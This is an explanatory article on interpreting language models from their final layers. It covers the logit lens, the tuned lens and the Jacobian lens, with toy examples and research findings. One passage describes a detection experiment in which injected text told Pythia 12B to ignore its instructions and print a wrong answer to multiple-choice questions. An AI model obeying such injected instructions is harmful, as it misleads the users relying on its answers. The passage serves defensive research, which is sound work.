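# Explaining a Language Model's Output from Its Final Layers

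## How the last layers turn an internal state into a word

A large language model takes in text and estimates what comes next. It has a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adjusts a long list of numbers, the model's internal state. After the last layer, a fixed calculation converts this list into a score for every word or word-piece the model can produce, and these scores are used to choose the reply one piece at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, also apply this calculation to the internal state at earlier layers. They use it to work out how much each part of the model contributed to the winning score, or to trace that score back towards the input. This explains how the model wrote out its answer, but it is harder to establish whether it also explains how the model reached that answer.

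### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens rather than words. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has its own fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside such models.

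The model first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds to it. This vector is called the residual stream, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the model can get a prediction from it by multiplying it by one fixed matrix. Most of the shift towards predicting the next token happens in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

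Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component that add to the residual stream, bring in information from earlier positions. Each head computes a "query" vector from the current position, and "key" and "value" vectors only from the current position and earlier ones. It compares the query with every key, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Another matrix maps this average to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream.

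The other kind is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention heads mainly move and combine information, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

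No component overwrites the stream. Everything goes in by addition, so the vector after the last layer, written h_L for a model with L layers, is a plain running sum:

h_L = starting vector + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added

Some recent models don't use a plain sum. In its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream into several parallel streams, and at every layer a matrix that depends on the input mixes them before the layer's output is added. An early contribution still reaches the end, but each mixing step reweights it. Most current models still use the plain sum, and this section assumes it.

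### From the final state to probabilities

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the closing calculation in a form that is standard across the literature:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

It is easiest to take from the inside out. The vector h_L is the residual stream at the last token position, after the last layer. The final normalisation, norm, rescales it. In the common version, RMSNorm, this means dividing the vector by its root mean square: square the entries, average the squares, take the square root. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first. (Both usually multiply each entry by a learned constant as well, which one can fold into the matrix that follows.)

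The unembedding, W_U, is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model computes a token's score, called its logit, by multiplying the token's row entry by entry with the normalised state and adding up the products. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of only two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the stream at the last position adds up as follows.

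| Contributor | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 3) |
| Attention head | (4, 0) |
| MLP layer | (3, 0) |
| Late neuron | (−1, −2) |
| **Final state** | **(7, 1)** |

The squares of 7 and 1 are 49 and 1. Their average is 25, so the root mean square is 5. Dividing by 5 gives a normalised state of (1.4, 0.2), which the unembedding converts into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

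| Token | Row of the unembedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 2.8 | 0.72 |
| Rome | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| the | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.07 |

(The probabilities add to 1.01 because of rounding.) Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit for Paris is 1.2 higher than the logit for Rome, and e to the power 1.2 is about 3.3, so Paris is about 3.3 times as likely as Rome.

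Real models differ from this one only in size, but the difference is large. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) uses a model that is small by present standards, and it has 36 layers with 20 attention heads each, 1,280 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Counting each head and each MLP layer once, 756 components add to the state before the readout. The unembedding alone has more than 64 million entries. (This model, too, keeps parallel streams, four of them.)

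The network outputs probabilities, and a separate procedure then picks the token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the toy model would answer Paris every time. With ordinary random sampling, it would answer Rome in about one run out of five, even though the network's computation would be the same as in the runs that gave Paris. The final state can therefore explain why Rome had a probability of 0.22, but not why it was picked in a particular run. The model then runs again on the text with the chosen token added, so a reply of two hundred tokens has two hundred final states, each with its own sum.

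### Why researchers start at the end

Anything that influences the next token's probabilities must do so through the last state. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, components pass information to each other only through the residual stream, as Liang and colleagues set out. Whatever the toy model computed at the token "Eiffel" can affect the next token only if an attention head brings it to the last position, and only to the extent that it changes the last state, (7, 1).

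The other attraction is that the map from this state to the logits is exact. It consists of the normalisation and the unembedding, which are part of the model, so anyone who has the weights can run it without fitting or guessing anything. Most directions inside a network have no such built-in translation into words. It is therefore tempting to use this map for more, either by applying it to the state at an earlier layer, which is the idea of the logit lens, or by using the fact that the state is a sum of the components' outputs to split a token's score among them.

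The calculation cannot be reversed. Normalisation removes the final state's overall size, so (14, 2) would give the same three probabilities as (7, 1), but this loss hardly matters. The serious loss happens earlier, when the contributions are added together. Suppose the attention head had contributed nothing and the MLP layer (7, 0). The final state would still be (7, 1) and Paris would still get 0.72, but the attention head would no longer have copied in part of the answer from elsewhere in the prompt. Liang and colleagues state the general result that different splits add up to the same state, and no method that uses only the state can recover the split.

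Someone with access to the whole network can record the split as it happens, which helps but doesn't fully explain it. The head added (4, 0) because of the weights it gave to earlier positions and the vectors it found there, and those came from earlier layers. The model may have linked this landmark to this city, or it may have picked up a shallow association between the token "Tower" and Paris, in which case it would answer the same way about the Tower of London. On this one prompt, the two could produce identical numbers from the head onwards. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that two whole models can match in every input and output while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

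So the readout settles which token scored highest, and by how much. It leaves open how the state came to be what it was.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any explanation built on this readout is post hoc, meaning that someone produces it after training by applying a separate method to the finished model. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) contrast post hoc explanations with models that are transparent by design, such as decision trees, whose branches a person can follow. They classify mechanistic interpretability as post hoc, even though it works on a model's insides. Training pushes a network towards good predictions, not towards a readable residual stream.

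A post hoc explanation can be convincing without matching what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the source of the usual terms for this. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome, worse than having no explanation.

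An explanation can also be useful without showing what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that explains outputs by highlighting words in the input. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People using it would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust the silly-looking explanations, even though the highlights have no connection to what drove the output.

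The same paper argues that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by how sensible it looks, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". This problem affects methods that decode internal states into vocabulary tokens, because words are easy to read as reasoning. A list such as "France, Paris, capital" at a middle layer looks like a train of thought whether or not the model used any of it. Barez and colleagues complain that common evaluation habits in the field make this worse by rewarding explanations "that are persuasive rather than faithful".

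An explanation short enough for a person to read can't be completely faithful, because it leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found. They would rather judge faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model on a particular task or kind of input. That degree is hard to measure. Researchers can inspect every number in an open model, but they can't look up which description of those numbers is right, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they have to use proxies, each with its own assumptions.

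### Ablation and activation patching

The proxies that matter most here are interventions. Instead of reading a state, the researcher changes it and watches the output.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average output over many texts, and then runs the rest of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If the model's output changes, the component mattered, but it may be hard to tell what it did. For example, ablating a head on "The Colosseum is in" could disrupt information about the landmark or about the sentence being in English.

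Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, say "The Louvre is in", saves an internal state, and inserts it at the matching point in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the scores then shift from Rome towards Paris, the saved state carried information about which landmark the prompt named, because the two prompts are otherwise nearly identical.

Patching a state from a normal run into a run on a spoiled prompt tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction, from the spoiled run into the normal one, tests whether the original state was necessary. The results can differ when two components must both work for the answer to appear. In that case, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, restoring either component alone does nothing, but breaking either one alone ruins the output.

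These tests are stronger evidence than any readout, but their results depend on how they are set up. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing how the prompt is corrupted or how success is measured could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts tested. If both prompts name a landmark, for example, patching won't reveal a component that handles landmarks in general.

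## Decoding earlier layers with the model's own output step

The calculation that turns the last residual-stream vector into probabilities also works on the vector from any earlier layer, because all these vectors have the same length. Applying it there is called the logit lens. The method takes h_l, the residual stream after layer l, and treats it as if it were the final state:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

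A researcher runs the model on a prompt, saves the residual stream after every layer at every token position, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to each saved vector. The result is a grid of layers by positions, with a ranked list of tokens in each cell. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and in the cell for layer 20 at the word "Tower", "France" is ranked first and "Paris" third.

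In the toy model from the previous section, the state at the last position is a running sum, so we can stop after each contribution and compute the probabilities from the sum so far.

| Stop after | State | Paris | Rome | the | KL divergence from final (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 3) | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.71 |
| Attention head | (5, 3) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
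| MLP layer | (8, 3) | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Late neuron | (7, 1) | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0 |

Paris becomes the top prediction after the attention head adds its output, and the later components increase its lead. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the final probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the final probability to the lens's probability. It is zero when the two sets match.

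### What the readout showed in GPT-2

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020), who tried it on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. A decent guess usually appeared around the middle layers, and later layers refined it. After "model with 175", for example, the readout passed through "million" before settling on a comma, though the real text continued with "billion". Even when the model's final top choice did not yet rank first by the middle layers, it was usually close.

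The input token, by contrast, disappeared from the readouts almost immediately. After one layer, the readouts already looked more like the final prediction than like the input. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected the layers to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output.

Some predictions emerged only in the late layers. Given a prompt that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and ended with "Other times, when people say", GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the word ranked low at that position until the last few layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, the word ranked fairly high throughout. The model may therefore have held the word there and copied it to the last position only near the end, which someone looking at the last position alone would miss. The post also presents the lens as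 a partial view because a state may hold information that does not show up as a prediction of the next token.

### Why it works at all

The logit lens could fail on a model that does exactly the same computation as GPT-2. If the toy model kept its two numbers in the opposite order until the last layer and then switched them back, its answers would not change. But after the attention head, the lens would decode (3, 5) instead of (5, 3), and would give "the" a probability of 0.50 and Paris 0.19.

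nostalgebraist gives two reasons why real models mostly avoid this. The first is the residual connection. Because each layer only adds to the state, keeping the same coordinates takes no effort, while changing them takes work. The second is weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights during training. One change of size 4 costs 16 under such a penalty, but four changes of size 1 cost only 4 in total. Training therefore favours many small steps in a shared set of coordinates.

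This still doesn't explain why a concept the model uses partway through its layers should lie along the same direction as the word for it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, offers a guess. Many parts of a network may need to write and read the concept "basketball", so they need to use the same direction for it. In some contexts the model goes on to output "basketball", and training on those contexts keeps pushing the shared direction towards the word's output direction. Pushes in other directions vary from prompt to prompt and tend to cancel out.

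### Where it breaks

How well the logit lens works depends heavily on the model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it did poorly on several open models released after GPT-2. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their example text, even with a workaround from nostalgebraist that runs the last layer before decoding. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, which had disappeared from GPT-2's readouts.

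One cause is that layers don't fully share coordinates. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the residual stream vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, another open model, and found that the pattern differs more between layers that are further apart. At layer 4, two entries that vary very widely appear and dominate the comparison. The final normalisation divides by the vector's size, so a few huge entries can shrink all the others in the readout. The pattern often also changes sharply at the last layer, the only one the unembedding was built to decode.

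Another problem is that the lens ranks some tokens high whatever the prompt. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a large body of text and compared them with the final layer's averages. An unbiased lens would give the same averages, even if it was wrong about individual prompts. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

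The unembedding itself may bias the rankings toward common tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that English words may have slightly larger numbers in their rows of the unembedding, perhaps because models produce them more often than words in other languages. Their scores would then vary more from one state to the next, so they would reach the top of a list more often. A common word at the top of an early layer's list may therefore reveal little about the prompt.

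The bias also makes it risky to read a column of the grid as the model revising its prediction. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational person's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because anyone who knew that a probability was about to fall should already have lowered it. With the logit lens, one can often predict which tokens' probabilities will fall, because the lens overrates those tokens.

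### The tuned lens

The logit lens is equivalent to running the model with every later layer's contribution set to zero. But later layers may add something similar on every prompt, in which case zero is a poor stand-in. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in the same paper, replaces the zero with a learned constant vector, b_l. It also multiplies the state by a learned matrix, A_l, which can rotate or stretch layer l's coordinates into those of the final layer:

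tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The tuned lens has a separate affine map for each layer l, which multiplies a vector by a matrix A_l and then adds a constant vector b_l. The language model's weights stay frozen during training. A_l starts as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and training then adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

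The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, right or wrong, rather than the token that came next in the text. Learning facts about language that the model lacks therefore doesn't lower the lens's training loss. If the model is about to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the lens does best by predicting Rome too.

Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses on models of up to 20 billion parameters, using perplexity, a measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit the actual next tokens. A perplexity of 20 is as bad as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison, including on BLOOM, and much less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also gave more consistent results across separately trained models. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further, with at most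 0.3 bits per byte of extra KL divergence.

### Causal basis extraction

A trained lens can predict the output well from features that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which searches for the directions in the residual stream that most influence the lens. The method erases a direction by replacing the state's component along it with the average over many texts, and measures the direction's influence by how much the lens's probabilities change, in KL divergence. It searches first for the most influential direction, then for the most influential one at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on.

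The researchers then erased the same directions from the real state, ran the model's remaining layers and measured how much the output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that had the largest effect on the lens's output also tended to have the largest effect on the model's. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and erasing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

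In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens's probabilities and the model's shift in the same way. They took the ten most important directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and swapped in values from a different text. The lens's shift matched the model's better at later layers, and somewhat better with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

This is good evidence that the tuned lens draws on features the model uses, but weaker evidence that the words the lens prints reflect what the model has computed by a given layer. At an early layer, a feature marking that the answer should be a colour may well influence both the model's answer and the lens's prediction. The lens could then print "red" before the model has identified which object the question is about.

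### Skipping ahead to the answer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a team at Anthropic compared lenses on a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after an unstated intermediate step, "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until about 58% of the way through, then showed both "Mars" and "red".

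This happens because training minimises the KL divergence between the tuned lens's probabilities and the model's final ones, which are almost entirely on "red". Any probability the lens gives to "Mars" leaves less for "red" and raises the divergence, so training penalises the lens for showing the intermediate step. It also rewards the lens for turning any early cue that correlates with the answer into the answer itself. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* similarly argues that a fitted map gives the best guess about the final layer from the current state, which mixes in concepts that later layers have yet to compute.

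The Anthropic team also tested this on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted how often each lens placed the concept among its top tokens at any layer. The tuned lens did so less often than the logit lens, and almost never on two of the sets, word association and poetry. The next token at the chosen position was a full stop in one of these sets and a line break in the other, so a lens that predicts the next token well would show little else. The team also tested its own rival method, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained correction with a layer's average effect on the output, but the comparison between the two older lenses doesn't depend on whether the new one works.

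In the same comparison, the learned matrix A_l did almost nothing in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. When the team removed the constant b_l, the tuned lens's readouts at those layers became nearly identical to the logit lens's, so its advantage there came from b_l, which is the same for every prompt. If this also holds for the Pythia models, some of the tuned lens's lower perplexity at early layers comes from a better default guess rather than from extra information read from the state.

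### When predicting the output is the aim

Skipping ahead is a fault only if the aim is to see intermediate steps. The documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software describes the method as a way to see the best prediction that can be made from an intermediate state. Such predictions are useful for finding how early the output becomes predictable, or for spotting prompts on which the prediction develops strangely.

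Belrose and colleagues tried the second use on prompt injections, texts that tell a model to ignore its instructions and do something else. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions with an added text that told the model to print a wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each answer at every layer and gave these probabilities to standard outlier detectors trained only on normal prompts. With the tuned lens, the better of two detectors separated normal from injected prompts perfectly on five of the nine tasks. With the logit lens, the same detector scored only 0.61 on two of those five tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a simpler method that uses a single middle layer and no lens did about as well overall, and the tuned lens beat it on only one task.

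The tuned lens was more clearly useful for estimating how hard a question is. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers Pythia 12B needed before the lens's top answer stopped changing. Questions that needed more layers also tended to take the model longer to learn during training, and this link was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) used both lenses to track how close each layer of a protein model comes to the final prediction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used tuned-lens readouts across layers as an intermediate level between the full internal state, which holds the most information about the input, and the generated text, which holds the least.

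The trained correction doesn't always help. In models that take images, the language model receives vectors that represent parts of the picture. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million of these vectors. The tuned lenses beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one pairing of language model and image encoder, but did worse for the other three. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, found little difference between the logit lens and tuned lenses on 100 prompts, though it trained each lens only once.

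### The logit lens in current research

Many researchers still use the original version, which needs no training. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses it and discusses that choice as a limitation. It is hard to get from a suggestive grid to a general finding. At a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for 13 philosophy graduate students, one participant looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The participant couldn't see how to draw firm conclusions about the model from this.

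Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) counted such readings in *The Latin Substrate*, a study of transliteration, which means rewriting a word in another script while keeping its sound. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed pieces of the word in Latin letters, "ka", "adu" and "va", before the Devanagari characters appeared. For more than 130 words and five target scripts, the researchers then measured how often the top token at each of the last ten layers was a piece in Latin letters with a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared for every target script, and the pattern held in the other models they tested.

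They caution that the probabilities can be badly calibrated, especially in early layers, because training never prepared the intermediate states for the unembedding. They used only the last ten layers, nearly a third of the smallest model, because the Latin letters were visible there in their examples. For the "tiger" example, they chose Llama-2-13B because newer models split Devanagari characters into smaller pieces, which makes the readout hard to follow. They treat the result as evidence that Latin letters can be decoded from these states, not as direct evidence that the letters cause anything.

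To get causal evidence, they used activation patching, replacing the outputs of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, most of them in late layers, with outputs from a run on the same prompt in Devanagari. The model switched from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts when they patched the heads at every step, and on 36% when they patched them only for the first token. These heads therefore influence which script the model writes in. The logit lens readings had suggested that the model needs the Latin spelling to produce the Devanagari one, but this experiment didn't test that.

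## Correcting the readout by each layer's average effect on the output

The tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer because it is trained to match the model's output. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to correct the readout without this training target, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they measured how small changes to a layer's state alter the final state, averaged the results over many texts, and used the average to translate that layer's states into the final layer's coordinates.

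### Measuring the effect of a small change

If a calculation turns one list of numbers into another, its Jacobian is a table with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. Each entry is the rate at which the output number changes when the input number changes very slightly.

In the version of the toy model that keeps its two numbers in the opposite order until the last layer, the state after the attention head is (3, 5), and the logit lens wrongly puts "the" first. If the later components add fixed amounts whatever the state is, raising the first number by 0.01 raises the second number of the final state by 0.01, and raising the second number raises the first by the same amount. The Jacobian is then the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying (3, 5) by it gives (5, 3), from which the unembedding gives Paris a probability of 0.50, as in the normal version of the model.

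The fixed amounts that the later components add don't appear in the Jacobian, because they stay the same when the state changes. A tuned lens could learn them as its constant b_l. It would then produce the final state, (7, 1), and give Paris 0.72 before the MLP layer runs.

In a real model, later components do respond to the state, and attention carries its effects to later positions. The J-lens averages over all of this:

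J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Here h_l,t is the residual stream after layer l at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. The fraction is the Jacobian of the second with respect to the first. The average runs over positions t, positions t′ and about 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one matrix per layer, and the readout uses it in front of the model's own last steps:

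lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The lens makes another approximation besides the averaging. Its matrix describes the effect of small changes to the state, but the lens multiplies the whole state by it. A rule for small changes isn't guaranteed to hold for something so large, so the lens has to be justified by how well it works.

If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula is the logit lens. The final state is the current state plus whatever the later layers add, so at a single position the Jacobian is the identity plus a term for how those additions change with the current state. Near the end of the network, few layers remain to contribute to that term. This fits the Anthropic team's finding that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers.

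### Why the average matters

Suppose a neuron activates only when the state contains both "Mars" and a request for a colour, and then adds "red". On a prompt asking for the colour of Mars, the neuron is active, so slightly more "Mars" produces slightly more "red". A Jacobian computed on that prompt alone would translate "Mars" partly into "red", the same fault the tuned lens has. On almost any other text the neuron is inactive, and a slight increase in "Mars" isn't enough to activate it. Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts therefore nearly removes the link from "Mars" to "red", but keeps the more general link between "Mars" in the state and "Mars" in the output.

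Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* makes a related argument based on the size of the change. A fitted map mixes in concepts that later layers have yet to compute, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of slightly increasing one concept, such as "basketball", on an arbitrary prompt. The change is too small to trigger further processing, so the output moves only towards what is already in the state. This argument works for inactive neurons, but a tiny change still passes through a neuron that is already active, as in the Mars example. In that case, the averaging has to remove the effect of later processing.

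Averaging may also hide a concept's link to the output if the model uses the concept in only one narrow kind of context. Nanda suggests that a concept may not lie along a widely shared direction if only one circuit writes it and only one other reads it. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

The average includes later positions because models often retrieve facts before they use them. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word at that point, so a lens based on the next token is unlikely to rank it highly. But attention moves the stored fact forward, which raises the score of "basketball" a few tokens later, and the derivatives with t′ greater than t capture this effect.

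### Comparison with the older lenses

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave interpretable words at depths where the logit lens did not, although in roughly the first third of the layers its readouts were mostly noise too. When the Anthropic team told the model to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The team still found the logit lens useful, though less reliable than the J-lens, and ranked it above the tuned lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

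Most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting future tokens. Nanda cites a comparison in the paper's appendix, where versions of the J-lens restricted to a single output position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The Anthropic team reports that even these versions gave visibly better readouts in earlier layers, especially toward the end of the network's middle layers. Nanda thinks the tests could have missed this improvement. An intermediate concept counted as found if it appeared at any layer, and many such concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well.

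Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens to interpret what individual neurons add to the residual stream, and tested their interpretations by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This suggests that the change of coordinates between layers matters less than the rationale for the J-lens implies. The finding can be consistent with the drift that Belrose and colleagues measured, since the mixture of contents in the stream can change from layer to layer while each direction keeps its meaning. It also suggests that the logit lens fails in middle layers partly because it reads states as predictions of the next token when they mostly hold other information.

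### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Multiplying the unembedding by J_l gives a matrix whose rows, one per token, are the J-lens vectors. Each is a direction in layer l's residual stream, and a state that points further along it has a higher score for that token, before normalisation. In the toy model with the reversed numbers, the unembedding row for Paris is (2, 0), and its J-lens vector after the attention head is (0, 2). The dot product of this vector with the state (3, 5) is 10, the same score that the unembedding row gives to (5, 3).

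The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions. One can therefore typically build any state by combining these vectors, and in many different ways, so knowing that a state is some combination of them is uninformative.

The Anthropic team found that only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active at a time, and used this to define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. To find the J-space part of a state, the team searches for the few vectors and weights that best approximate it. The remainder, which is most of the state, is the non-J-space part. The list of vectors the search finds tends to be less repetitive than an ordinary ranking, where several near-synonyms can score highly because their vectors overlap.

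The paper's larger claim is that the J-space works like a global workspace, a term from a neuroscience theory for a small shared store that many separate brain processes can read. Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in such a store, but treats the J-space as an approximation to it, because the store probably includes concepts that have no token and averaged Jacobians are bound to be noisy. Nanda also points out that the method finds the variables in a computation, meaning what the model has stored at some point, but doesn't show how the model computed them.

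### Swapping two coordinates

To test whether a word in the readout affects the output, the Anthropic team exchanges it for another word and lets the model carry on. Given the J-lens vectors of two tokens, they work out how much of each vector the state contains, swap the two amounts, and leave everything else in the state as it was. In symbols, if V is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the amounts are c = V⁺h. The new state is

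h_new = h + V(swapped c − c)

For example, suppose "soccer" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "rugby" has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vectors overlap, as those of related words usually do. The state (4.6, 0.8, 4) is the sum of four parts "soccer", one part "rugby", and a remainder of (0, 0, 4) that no combination of the two vectors can produce. Swapping the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" while keeping the remainder gives (3.4, 3.2, 4). The score for "soccer" falls from 4.6 to 3.4, and the score for "rugby" rises from 3.4 to 4.6.

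In one experiment, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked highly in a late layer's readout, and the model answered "Soccer". When the team swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every token position, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, swaps reliably moved the new item towards the top of the model's predictions. The team also used swaps on the hidden intermediate steps of reasoning problems.

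A further experiment compared the J-space part of a concept with the rest of it. The researchers computed each concept's vector by recording the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder, and repeated the naming experiment with each part scaled to the same size. Swaps along the J-space parts put the new item among the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves and 5% for the remainders. The rate for the remainders fell to zero when the researchers also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, which kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

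The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on output tokens, so we would expect those directions to control which word the model names. The remainders almost completely failed to do so, which is more informative because they contain most of each concept's vector.

Swaps are less reliable than they may look from these figures. Nanda expects errors in the J-lens vectors to matter more for changing a state than for reading it. A partly wrong vector removes only part of the concept, and making a larger change to compensate also moves the state further in the wrong directions.

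### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia received an advance draft of the paper and reproduced its core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens each and measured effects on the second-to-last layer rather than the last. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt, where the states are unusually large.

The small number of prompts probably made little difference. In Anthropic's own tests, ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000, and even one gave respectable results. Using fewer prompts saves computation, because fitting the lens takes backward passes, which are calculations that work back from an output through the layers. The number of passes grows with both the number of prompts and the width of the residual stream. In Qwen 3.6 27B, each residual stream vector has 5,120 numbers, so each layer's matrix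 has about 26 million entries.

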